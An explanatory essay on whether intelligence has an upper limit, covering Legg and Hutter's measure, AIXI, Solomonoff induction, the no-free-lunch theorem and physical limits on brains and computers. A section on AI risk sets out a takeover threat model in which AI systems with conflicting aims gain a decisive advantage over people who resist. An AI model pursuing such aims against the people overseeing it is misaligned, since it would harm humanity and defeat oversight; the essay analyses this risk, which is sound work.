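# Is there a ceiling on intelligence, and do environment and body set it?

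## What a ceiling on intelligence would be, and why it matters for AI risk

A ceiling on intelligence is a level of performance that no animal or machine can exceed on a stated measure and in a stated set of environments. The distance between the best human performance and that level is the headroom. Mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the middle of the twentieth century about whether such a ceiling exists and how much headroom it leaves. The answer matters in practice now that companies are trying to build AI systems more capable than people. If human intelligence is already near the ceiling, those systems may be faster and cheaper than people without being much cleverer. If it is far below, people may be unable to outwit or control them.

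The ceiling on performance and the headroom below it depend on both the measure and the environment. For example, a taxi driver crossing a large city can only get from the station to the airport so fast, because of the distance and the traffic. A good local driver may already be within a few minutes of the fastest possible time. If we instead measured the yearly takings of a whole fleet, or moved her to a city she had never seen, the ceiling and the headroom would both change, even though her brain stayed the same.

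Some philosophers doubt that one scale could rank all minds. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI systems to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and to make errors that few humans would make. On that view, there are many ceilings on intelligence, and humans can be close to one and far below another.

### Two definitions, two ceilings

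In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for what psychologists' definitions of intelligence had in common and settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, and its environment is everything it observes and acts on. Learning counts because the agent does not know its environment in advance, but only to the extent that it helps the agent achieve its goals. For example, the better taxi driver is the one who gets more passengers where they want to go, in more cities and in worse weather.

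The AI researcher François Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by results alone, because engineers can bring a system to any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A high score may therefore reveal little about the system. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill, allowing for what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks differ from the old. By this definition, if two newcomers to a city have the same map and make the same fifty trips, the one who drives better afterwards is more intelligent. Chollet does not present this as the only valid definition.

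The two overlap more than the contrast suggests. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child, who adapts quickly, is as intelligent as an adult, who makes fewer mistakes. They conclude that intelligence seems to be the ability to learn as fast as the problem allows.

The two definitions imply different ceilings, though. Under the first, the ceiling is the best result anyone could get, and a system can approach it by gaining experience. Under the second, it is the least experience from which anyone could work out how the city runs. Suppose a bridge closes every Friday evening and nobody has told the driver. No learner can discover this before the first Friday. A driver who works it out after three Fridays is within a factor of three of the best possible learner, so no machine can beat her at this by a factor of a thousand. She may still get far worse results than a dispatcher who sees every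 car in the city at once.

Chollet thinks humans are close to the second kind of ceiling. In a post that Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound" and compares raising it to making a ball rounder, where further polishing eventually makes little difference. Towell agrees that humans learn efficiently, but only on the kinds of problems their ancestors faced, which break down into a few parts, and not on problems with thousands of interacting variables.

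*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2023) also equates intelligence with efficient generalisation and derives an upper bound for it. The bound depends on the vocabulary in which a system can represent its task. Bennett concludes that no real system reaches the bound, because engineers can build only finite vocabularies.

Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that researchers have not agreed on whether intelligence is capability or capability per unit of input. Two people could therefore accept every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether it had surpassed human intelligence. The first definition seems more relevant to risk, because a machine that needed a million lessons to learn a trade could still compete with humans in it.

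### Four questions

Asking whether intelligence has a limit may mean any of four things. One is whether an upper bound exists, and the answer depends partly on the scale. Let *p* be the share of trips that the taxi driver completes without a wrong turn, which cannot exceed 1. The average number of trips per wrong turn is 1/(1 − *p*), which is 100 when *p* is 0.99, 1,000 when *p* is 0.999, and grows without limit as *p* approaches 1. The same flawless driver therefore scores 1 on the first scale and infinity on the second. Ord makes this point about measures of AI reliability. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, applies the same transformation to chess and finds the bounded scale more natural there. He adds that the real world is vastly richer than chess, so its scale might be genuinely unbounded. Legg and Hutter's measure, in its mathematical form, does have a maximum, achieved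 by a theoretical agent called AIXI.

Proving that a bound exists does not establish how far above human level it lies. Walsh (2016) suggests in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that intelligence may run into limits that emerge from complexity itself. He compares them to Dunbar's number, a limit of roughly 100 to 250 stable relationships in human groups, which researchers inferred from the correlation between brain size and group size in primates. Walsh sees no reason to suppose that humans are close to such a limit or that it lies far beyond them.

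Then there is the possibility that surroundings or body hold a system below what it could otherwise reach. A gifted driver who has never left her village knows nothing of motorway junctions, and one with a fogged windscreen cannot use what she knows. Chollet has argued that the environment is the binding limit for every mind. Ord lists several lower ceilings at which AI could stall:

- the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows
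- the best possible neural network may fall short of what some other design could do with the same computing power
- the training data may lack whatever people never put into words
- the first system in a chain of self-improving systems may have flaws that stop the climb early.

Some limits affect only the speed of improvement. If the driver can test her Friday-evening route only on Friday evenings, she gets 52 trials a year however clever she is, but she can keep improving year after year. Ord treats this case separately, as a floor on the time each round of improvement takes. If each round takes a time *T* and multiplies a system's capability by 1 + *k*, then after a time *t* capability has grown by a factor of (1 + *k*)^(*t*/*T*). A minimum value of *T* limits how fast capability can grow, but not how high it can eventually get. Ord thinks such a floor is likely because some rounds are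 slow. Designing a successor to today's chip-printing technology takes decades, and designing a better way to train a model takes months. A floor of this kind would give people more time to respond to advancing AI.

### Limits on thinking and limits on what thinking achieves

A taxi driver who plans perfectly can still get stuck behind an overturned lorry. Her memory, speed of thought and quality of inference limit her thinking, but what that thinking can achieve also depends on the road. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe even a superintelligence, a system far more capable than humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, as neither omniscient nor omnipotent. It would still be limited by the speed of light, measurements of finite precision, problems that need too much computation to solve, and experiments that run at the pace of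 the physical world. They also acknowledge that it is hard to tell from this list whether any particular feat, such as curing ageing, would be impossible for such a system.

Hutter separates the two kinds of limit with a thought experiment. If we speed up an agent but not its environment, the agent has more time to think about each observation, which should improve its decisions. But it receives no more observations than before, and there may be a limit to how much anyone can do with a fixed amount of information.

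For some tasks the gain from extra thought runs out early. Bennett remarks that making a person more intelligent is unlikely to improve their driving, and that intelligence doesn't help in finding meaning in random noise. The driving example is convincing as long as the task stays fixed, but a cleverer agent may change the task. She may notice that the passenger could take the train, or that a telephone call would do instead of the meeting. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent proponent of the view that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, gives a historical example of an overlooked option in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). Someone in 1517 who was shown the design of an air conditioner could not tell that it would cool a house, because they would not know how gas pressure relates to temperature. People who estimate a ceiling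 from the options they can see may therefore set it too low, though this doesn't show that a better option exists in any given case.

### The claim that humans are far from the summit

Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012). The best-known statement of the idea came from the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. He welcomed this, provided the machine stayed docile enough to tell people how to control it.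 The abstract of his paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), begins with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

Good assumed that intelligence could rise far above the human level. His chain of better and better designers depends on that assumption, and later writers have tried to justify it. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes the human brain as a specific and limited organ, with constraints on its cell count, energy supply and signalling speed that other systems need not share. He also points to the variation in ability among people and between species, and to the tasks at which machines have already overtaken humans. Yudkowsky, writing for MIRI, responds to the objection that even the greatest geniuses never took over the world. He argues that all humans share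 one basic brain design, so the spread among them is weak evidence of what other designs could do, just as the cleverest chimpanzee is no guide to whether humans can reach the Moon.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the claim more bluntly in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The page *How smart could a superintelligence get?* answers "Very smart". They write that wherever brains fall short of what physics permits, machines could come close to the limit. Genewein and colleagues are more guarded, but they also think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts large collectives of AI systems. Hutter knows of no good argument that humans are near the top. He doubts that people are already nearly optimal at achieving their goals, but he "cannot rule out" that they are.

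These arguments give good reason to think that better thinking than ours is possible. They are weaker evidence of how much more it would achieve, because most of them concern the machinery of thought, and improving that doesn't remove limits set by the outside world. With ten times the memory, the taxi driver would still have to stop at red lights.

### How much headroom the risk argument needs

The argument for catastrophic risk has three main steps. People build AI systems far more capable than themselves, some of those systems pursue aims that conflict with human interests, and their greater ability lets them prevail when people resist. How far intelligence can exceed the human level matters to the first step and most of all to the last, which requires a decisive advantage, a lead large enough for one side to get its way against everyone else. The argument does not require AI systems to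 have unlimited intelligence, or even to surpass people at everything.

The lead needed to win depends on the contest. Arriving ten seconds sooner hardly matters on an ordinary taxi trip, but it wins the whole fare if two taxis are racing for the same passenger. Hutter raises the possibility that among agents close to the theoretical maximum, a tiny difference in measured intelligence might decide which of them survives. He compares this to sports decided by split seconds, but calls the analogy weak. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that strong superiority on one or two dimensions may be enough, and cite the Spanish conquistadors, who dominated other societies with no difference in brain size or design. The example shows that a modest lead can be decisive, but it is poor evidence about intelligence in particular, because the Spanish also brought smallpox and fought alongside local allies.

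Showing that a ceiling exists therefore does not show that AI is safe. LessWrong's *Harmless supernova* calls the opposite inference "bounded, therefore harmless". A supernova releases a finite amount of energy, but a flame-retardant suit will not protect anyone from it. Yudkowsky applies this to AI, arguing that the smartest possible mind cannot expand faster than light and will eventually run out of matter, but that neither limit should reassure people on Earth. He finds the same error in arguments about learning. Every learner needs some experience, but that does not mean it needs a great deal, or that gathering it takes decades instead of days. The LessWrong entry also lists a related fallacy, "undefinable, therefore harmless", which applies to anyone reassured by the lack of an agreed measure of intelligence.

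The absence of a ceiling would not by itself make AI dangerous. Suppose a system's capability has no ceiling but rises by only one unit each time its computing power doubles. Ten more units then take 1,024 times the computing power, and thirty more take about a billion times. Genewein and colleagues note that AI progress would be slow if returns diminished like this. A system could also improve without limit in some respects but not in others. Ord doubts that unlimited computing power would make today's kinds of system good at everything, because much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a program can check, and performance may level off on tasks that can't be checked this way. He also criticises discussions that assume an intelligence explosion would continue to perfect rationality, when it might stop well short. And however far a system could rise above human level,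 it would endanger people only if its aims conflicted with theirs and it had some means of acting on those aims.

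## AIXI: a mathematical upper bound

The maximum of Legg and Hutter's measure is the clearest example of a proven ceiling on general intelligence. Nobody can build AIXI, the agent that reaches this maximum, but its mathematics shows what would limit even a perfect reasoner.

### The formula

An agent π and an environment μ take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. Almost any task fits this scheme. In chess, the actions are moves, the observations are the opponent's replies, and a win brings a reward of 1. The agent's universal intelligence, written Υ (upsilon), is

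Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

The sum includes every environment that a computer program could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. *V*(π, μ) is the agent's total reward in environment μ, averaged over any chance events there.

*K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a record of a trillion coin flips almost certainly can't be produced by a program much shorter than the record itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit environment about one in a million.

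Some weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because they think intelligent agents follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. They point out that IQ tests reward the same habit. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the four numbers, but its next value is 58.

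The formula gives higher scores to agents that do well in many environments. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward so far, since such a program can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment.

### How AIXI predicts and plans

AIXI starts with every computable environment μ as a hypothesis, weighted by 2^(−*K*(μ)). After each observation it adjusts the weights by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, so environments that predicted the observation gain weight and those that ruled it out drop to zero. To choose an action, it considers every possible sequence of future actions and observations and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. It needs no separate instruction to explore because, as Genewein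 and colleagues explain, trying something unfamiliar already has a high expected reward when the information is likely to lead to more reward later.

No agent can score higher than AIXI. An agent's score is its expected reward in an environment drawn at random according to the measure's weights, and AIXI uses the same weights to choose the actions that maximise this expectation. Its top position therefore follows from the definition, and anyone who rejects the definition can reject the ceiling too.

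AIXI is also best only on average. In a particular environment, a specialist or even a less intelligent agent can beat it. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Answering "Yes" wins the note, except in the thirteenth round, when the questioner shoots anyone who says "Yes". A sensible player, who has learned that "Yes" wins and doesn't know about the exception, will say "Yes" in that round. A player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "No" and survive.

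### The least experience that could be enough

AIXI predicts using Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Suppose a program generates an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, and Solomonoff induction guesses each symbol before seeing it. Over the whole sequence, it guesses wrong at most *K* times, where *K* is the length of the shortest program that generates the sequence (restated in Leike and Hutter, 2015, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*).

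The candidate programs start with a total weight of at most 1, of which the correct program has 2^(−*K*). The method guesses whichever symbol has more weight behind it, so each wrong guess eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. After *m* mistakes, at most 2^(−*m*) is left. But the correct program is never eliminated, so at least 2^(−*K*) must be left, and *m* cannot exceed *K*.

An ideal predictor therefore makes at most 300 mistakes on a sequence generated by a 300-bit rule, even if the sequence runs for ever. There is also a minimum number of mistakes for some sequences. If a sequence repeats a block of 20 bits chosen by coin tosses, no predictor, however intelligent, can average fewer than ten mistakes on the first 20 bits, because nothing it has seen helps to predict them. This puts a ceiling on sample efficiency, which is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given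 level of skill. No method makes fewer errors than Solomonoff's when errors are averaged over all computable environments with his weights.

The theorem limits how many mistakes the predictor makes, but not when it makes them. A program might print a million 0s and then switch to 1s, and the predictor would make a mistake at the switch. Leike and Hutter add that if the shortest program is longer than the number of observations so far, the bound allows every prediction so far to be wrong. To compare a human learner with the ideal in some field, we would need to know how many bits it takes to write down the field's rules, which we usually don't.

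### Two doors

Predicting well doesn't guarantee a high reward. Suppose there are only two possible environments, with equal weight. In each, the agent faces two identical doors and may open one. In the first environment, the left door gives a reward of 1 and the right door gives 0. In the second, the rewards are swapped. Before the agent acts, it observes the same thing in both.

If the agent opens the left door with probability *p*, its expected reward is ½*p* + ½(1 − *p*), which is ½ whatever *p* is. The ceiling on the average score is therefore ½, although a reward of 1 is available in each environment. More memory or thinking time would not raise this ceiling, but a much less intelligent agent that had watched someone else find the reward would score 1.

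Now suppose the agent chooses ten times and earns one point each time it picks the good door. An agent that always opens the left door gets either 10 points or none, an average of 5. An agent that learns gets 10 points if its first choice is right and 9 if it is wrong, an average of 9.5. Intelligence therefore adds 4.5 points on average here, and only an agent that already knows which door is good can average 10.

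Leike and Hutter use one-choice environments, in which the first action leads permanently to "heaven" or "hell". They note that the full set of environments includes some that give maximum reward and others that give none, whatever the agent does, so no agent can score exactly 1 or 0. The ceiling is lower than the maximum reward because the agent lacks some information and can't get any reward in some environments.

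### No free lunch

Some critics argue that general intelligence is impossible in principle, citing the no-free-lunch theorem, which states that no method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. For example, three coin flips have eight possible sequences. If all eight are equally likely, only HHH and HHT remain after two heads, so every rule for guessing the third flip is right half the time. The same holds in a longer series, even after a thousand heads, if all sequences are equally likely.

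The theorem is correct, but it depends on the equal weights. Legg and Hutter reply that their measure doesn't use them. Yudkowsky makes the more practical point that we don't live in a world where the future is unrelated to the past. In his reply to Chollet for MIRI, he compares four ways of predicting a sequence of heads and tails:

- A fixed guess that heads has a 73% chance is ideal for a coin with that bias and poor for most others.
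- Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads at (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) after *M* heads and *N* tails. It gets close to 73% after a couple of hundred flips of the same coin, and would learn a 7% coin just as well.
- A human can also spot that HTTHTTHTT repeats. Laplace's rule would settle on a one-third chance of heads and never improve.
- Solomonoff induction can learn any pattern that a program can generate, once it has seen substantially more data than the length of the program.

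Each method on the list succeeds in a wider range of environments than the one before, and the extra generality reduces performance only slightly. For example, if the coin is fair, Laplace's rule soon gives a probability close to 50%.

The list also shows that intelligence could exceed the human level. The binary digits of pi look like coin flips to almost everyone, but a short program generates them, so Solomonoff induction would make a limited number of mistakes and then predict every digit. Whether the world contains many useful patterns that people miss in this way is an empirical question.

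The no-free-lunch argument shows only that every learner has to assume something about its environment. AIXI assumes that simpler environments are more likely, and *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor to justify this assumption. The criticism seems partly right. The regularity of our world is a good reason to expect patterns of some kind, but it doesn't show that each extra bit of complexity should halve a pattern's weight.

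### Can a real machine approach the bound?

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so no program can implement AIXI. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) points out that a machine built to that design would calculate forever and never act.

Leike and Hutter prove that computable agents can still get as close to the maximum as we like. If later rewards count for less and less, an agent can do this by looking up AIXI's first *k* moves in a stored table, for a large enough *k*, and then doing anything at all. Such a table exists mathematically, but with ten possible observations at each step and 100 steps, it would need about 10^100 entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and nobody has a way to fill it in. The proof therefore leaves open how close a machine of realistic size could get, which depends partly on physical limits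 on computing. Genewein and colleagues report that some algorithms approach AIXI as computing power grows, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains.

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) shows that every computable predictor fails completely on some sequence about as simple as itself. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor and outputting the opposite of each prediction. That program is just the predictor plus a few extra instructions. So a predictor that can learn every sequence of up to *n* bits of complexity must itself have a complexity of roughly *n* bits.

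This result rules out a short, elegant program that learns everything. It doesn't impose a common ceiling on computable predictors, because for any *n*, a predictor only slightly more complex than *n* bits can learn every computable sequence of complexity up to *n* bits. Programmers don't have to write all of that complexity by hand, since a system can acquire much of it from training data. The sequences in the proof are each constructed to defeat one particular predictor, so they may rarely occur in practice.

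### The choice of programming language

The length of the shortest program depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs it. For pure prediction, the choice of machine makes little difference in the long run. A program that translates one machine's language into another's has a fixed length, so switching machines adds at most a fixed number of mistakes.

Leike and Hutter show that agents have no such protection. They construct a reference machine on which a very short program describes a world where everything is normal while the agent follows some fixed routine, but its reward drops to zero forever the first time it deviates. An AIXI that starts with this machine's weights will follow the routine as long as it expects at least a little reward from it. It never discovers that the punishment isn't real, because an agent sees only the consequences of what it actually does,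 whereas a predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed.

With a suitable universal Turing machine, even an agent that does nothing can score almost the maximum on Legg-Hutter intelligence. An AIXI built for one machine can score close to the minimum when measured with another. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

Legg and Hutter had acknowledged in 2007 that the choice of reference machine could change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. That may be true of the machines people would actually choose, since the ones that change the rankings a lot are contrived. But nobody has found a principled way to say which machines are natural. The measure has a maximum on every reference machine, but the choice of machine affects which agent reaches it and how far below it other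 agents score.

### Agents inside their world

AIXI is separate from its environment, like a person playing a video game, while real agents are part of the world they act on. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, notes that agents like AIXI have to be larger than their environment, whereas a real agent is smaller than its environment and made of the same kind of parts. A real agent therefore cannot hold a complete model of the world, and the world can damage or rewrite it.

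In Orseau and Ring's measure of intelligence, the environment runs the agent's program, so the agent can never have more memory or computing power than its environment provides. They illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. The agent is a patch of cells containing a "heart", a pattern it must protect from moving shapes that can destroy it. The best agent is the starting program, up to a set length, that keeps the heart intact for longest on average. A ceiling still exists because there are finitely many programs up to that length, and at least one must be as good as any other. This ceiling is more realistic than AIXI's because the environment keeps changing while the agent computes.

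In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) ask how such an agent can best use its limited capacity. They prove that an agent inside its environment always has less capacity than the environment, however large the agent is. They score agents on "interactivity", which is high when an agent's behaviour keeps getting more complex but stays predictable from its past experience. Any agent that stops learning scores lower than it could.

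The result depends on a score that rewards continual change, and many tasks don't require continual change. Still, the result suggests that an embedded agent may always have more to learn that is useful, and a use for extra capacity. In the accompanying experiments, one simple kind of neural network did better as its capacity grew, while standard deep networks struggled to keep adapting, so extra capacity helps only if the learning method can use it.

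### Will AI level off near the human level?

Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, think this is unlikely, at least for AI systems working in large groups. To count as superintelligent in their report, a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology.

Their main reason is that digital minds have advantages that grow with computing power. They can take in information faster, think faster and hold more in working memory. Engineers can copy them along with everything they have learned, and the copies can pool their experience. Human brains cannot scale up in these ways. The report estimates that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year, combining a factor of 1.5 from better hardware, 2.5 from more spending on hardware and 3 from better algorithms, which multiply to 11.25. Ten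 more years at tenfold a year would multiply it by ten billion.

They also argue from the theory of AIXI. Training a large model to predict huge amounts of data roughly approximates, with limited resources, what Solomonoff induction does perfectly. Adding planning to such a predictor would follow the same design as AIXI. They therefore see no fundamental theoretical obstacle between today's methods and superintelligence. However, they call these arguments incomplete and inconclusive, and note that current models are still weak at continual learning and robust planning.

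The case against a plateau at the human level is strong, because it would be a coincidence if machines so different from brains stopped improving at the same point. How far above that level they could get is less clear. A million fast copies facing the two doors would do no better on the first choice than one slow human. But if there were a million pairs of doors with the same arrangement, one copy could try the first pair and tell the others, so pooling experience helps wherever the environment offers many chances to learn the same thing. Machines may also have a disadvantage. The report cites Neil Lawrence, who argues that people form deep, compact models of the world because they can communicate so little at a time, and machines with fast connections may not be under that pressure.

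### Why the theory can't place humans on the scale

Growth in intelligence can be explosive for a long time before it meets a limit. Hutter observes that a maximum would, at face value, make an intelligence explosion impossible. Ord notes, however, that if the plateau lies many orders of magnitude above the starting point, a model of explosive growth could fit a very large range of capabilities before it broke down. The formula doesn't specify how far the maximum is from the starting point.

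One difficulty is that nobody knows how humans would score. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in extremely simple environments, but find it hard to say how well people would do in more complex ones, because much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses. They wonder whether people would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms.

The weights cause a second problem. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe can add at most 2^(−1,000), or about 10^(−301), to an agent's score. If our world takes at least that many bits to describe, an agent could go from helpless to supremely capable in it and its score would barely change.

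The problem is worse because the score also depends on the choice of reference machine. If a computer could in principle reproduce a person's behaviour, Leike and Hutter's theorem implies that some reference machine puts that person's score as close to the maximum as we like. A similar construction gives a machine that puts the same person near zero and leaves the maximum near 1, by giving most of the weight to a world that punishes whatever the person does first.

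Tests can avoid some of these problems by using a computable measure of complexity and a limited set of tasks. Legg and Hutter describe the C-Test, devised by José Hernández-Orallo, which asks people to continue sequences of letters. The sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m, while c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d has a complexity of 14. Researchers have given the test to people and got sensible results. It can be used to compare how well people and machines spot patterns, but nothing the test-taker does changes the letters, so it leaves out exploring, planning and acting.

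## The human brain and the physical limits of computing

Researchers can't use AIXI's formula to work out how far humans are from the maximum, but they can make a cruder comparison by estimating how much computation a brain performs and how much the best possible machine could perform with the same energy or mass. By most estimates, the machine could perform thousands of times more, or higher still. It is much harder to estimate how much the extra computation would increase intelligence.

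### Why brains are not bigger or finer

The human brain makes up 2% of the body's weight and burns 20% of the calories the body uses at rest, according to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel thinks this energy demand limited the brains of the other great apes. They have 20 to 40 billion neurons (nerve cells) and large bodies, and must spend up to eight hours a day foraging to feed both. Humans have 86 billion neurons. In her view, our ancestors could feed so many only because they learned to cook, which let them get more calories from their food.

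Communication uses four fifths of the energy in the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. Neurons send signals along thin fibres called axons, and a bigger brain needs longer ones, so signals take longer to arrive. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and increases its speed by only about 40%. Thicker axons also take up more room. If the bundle joining the two halves of a bigger brain thickened enough to prevent any extra delay, it would push the halves apart.

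Smaller neurons would sit closer together and use less energy, but noise limits how small they can be. An axon carries a signal by opening ion channels, protein valves that heat can also open at random. One stray opening makes little difference in a thick axon, which has many channels, but it can set off a false signal in a thin one. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin told Scientific American that axons become "impossibly noisy" at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres, while *Axonal Noise as a Source of Synaptic Variability* cites a limit of 80 to 100 nanometres. The brain's thinnest axons probably already misfire about six times a second, and slightly thinner ones would misfire more than 100 times a second.

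The same problem affects the rest of the cell. Calculations in *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding* suggest that compartments less than 5 micrometres across fire spontaneously more than ten times a second. Such compartments also have too little room for the mitochondria needed to power this firing.

Skull size is probably the easiest of these constraints to relax. The birth canal limits the size of a baby's head, but a caesarean section bypasses it. The limits set by energy use, wiring and noise would remain.

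### What a larger brain would gain

Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, argues that a primate brain reaches its maximum processing capacity at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the size of ours, because beyond that wiring takes up too much space. White matter, the tissue made of long-distance axons, fills 9% of a pygmy marmoset's brain and about 35% of a human's. Hofman's model predicts that it would fill about half of a 3,000 cm³ brain. By these figures, that brain would be slightly more than twice the size of ours but have only about 1.7 times as much tissue other than white matter.

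Hofman concludes that humans have nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence, which seems too pessimistic even on Hofman's own numbers. The proposed peak is at a brain 2.6 times the size of ours. For comparison, *Messing with the mind* gives a braincase of about 450 ml for hominins (humans and their extinct relatives) of three million years ago and 1,350 ml today, a threefold increase. The gains would shrink as brains approached the peak, though, and the peak is an extrapolation to a size that no living primate has reached.

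Laughlin doubts that brains face any hard limit comparable to the speed of light. In Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, an earlier version of the article, he expects diminishing returns instead.

Returns diminish faster in some brain designs than in others. A rodent species whose brain has twice the mass of another's has only about 60% more neurons, because the neurons themselves are bigger. Most primate neurons stay small as brains get larger, so a primate brain with twice the mass has roughly twice as many. A rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms, so anyone who had studied only rodents might have concluded that a brain like ours was impossible.

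Some biologists think evolution has run out of such improvements. Gerhard Roth points out that honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals have very different brains but the same basic circuits for vision, smell and navigation, which suggests that little is left to improve. However, these circuits are all made of neurons, so their similarity may show that evolution has found the best way to arrange neurons, but it is not evidence about machines made of something else.

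### The limits on any machine

Physics limits machines too, and the most relevant limit for a computer running on ordinary power is Landauer's. Erasing a bit turns two possible states, 0 and 1, into one, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the machine to release heat in the process. The minimum is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^(−23) joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, the minimum is about 3 × 10^(−21) joules per bit. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, which at that temperature is enough to erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second.

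How much of this the brain uses depends on how much computing it does. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, estimated this by counting the signals that cross synapses, the junctions between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each neuron fires about 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 floating-point operations (FLOP) for each signal, where one FLOP is an arithmetic operation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. That gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP a second, and Carlsmith's best guess is that 10^15 would be enough to match the brain's abilities.

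As a check, Carlsmith scaled up from a program that recognises images, using rough guesses about how much of the brain does the same job. The middle estimate from this method was 10^15 to 10^16. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10^15, and *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 but says the question has no canonical answer.

We can't compare FLOP directly with bit erasures, because one FLOP may erase many bits. If each FLOP erases ten bits, then 10^15 FLOP a second means 10^16 erasures a second, and the Landauer limit is about 700,000 times higher. At the top of Carlsmith's range, the limit is still about 7,000 times higher.

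Some published estimates are far larger. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) puts the brain's maximum at 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP a second and assumes that each operation erases 128 bits. Erasing that many bits would take at least 2.37 watts, close to the 3 watts or so that the paper assigns to the brain's computing and communication, so the brain would be almost perfectly efficient. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) cites a range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP a second for simulating a brain, depending on the level of biological detail. The top of that range is far more than ordinary computing could do on 20 watts. That figure measures how hard it is to simulate the brain's chemistry on a computer, which may have little to do with how much useful computing the chemistry does.

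Carlsmith warns that even the Landauer figure isn't a strict upper bound, because it applies only to operations that erase information. In theory, a machine can do almost any calculation reversibly, with very few erasures. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) add in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* that a machine with blank memory can copy information into it while releasing almost no heat, but blanking the memory took energy, and blanking it again will too. The limit holds for machines that keep reusing their memory in the ordinary way.

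Two other limits are so high that they hardly matter in practice. Bremermann's limit follows from quantum mechanics and caps computation at about 10^50 bits a second per kilogram of matter. *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015) cites a similar calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd, who found that a one-kilogram computer could perform about 10^51 operations a second if it converted all its mass to energy. Such a computer would be hotter than the centre of the Sun. The Bekenstein bound caps how much information fits into a region of a given size and energy. For a sphere with the size and mass of a brain, the bound is about 2.5 × 10^42 bits, while *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* puts the brain's memory at about 10^16 bits.

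The speed of light matters more. The fastest nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second, and light travels three million times faster. In the thousandth of a second that a fast nerve signal needs to cover 10 centimetres, light covers 300 kilometres. A computer the size of a small country could therefore send messages across itself about as quickly as a brain does. Signal delays would still be a problem for very large machines, as they are for large animals. Signals take more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's.

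### How far AI could progress before it hits these limits

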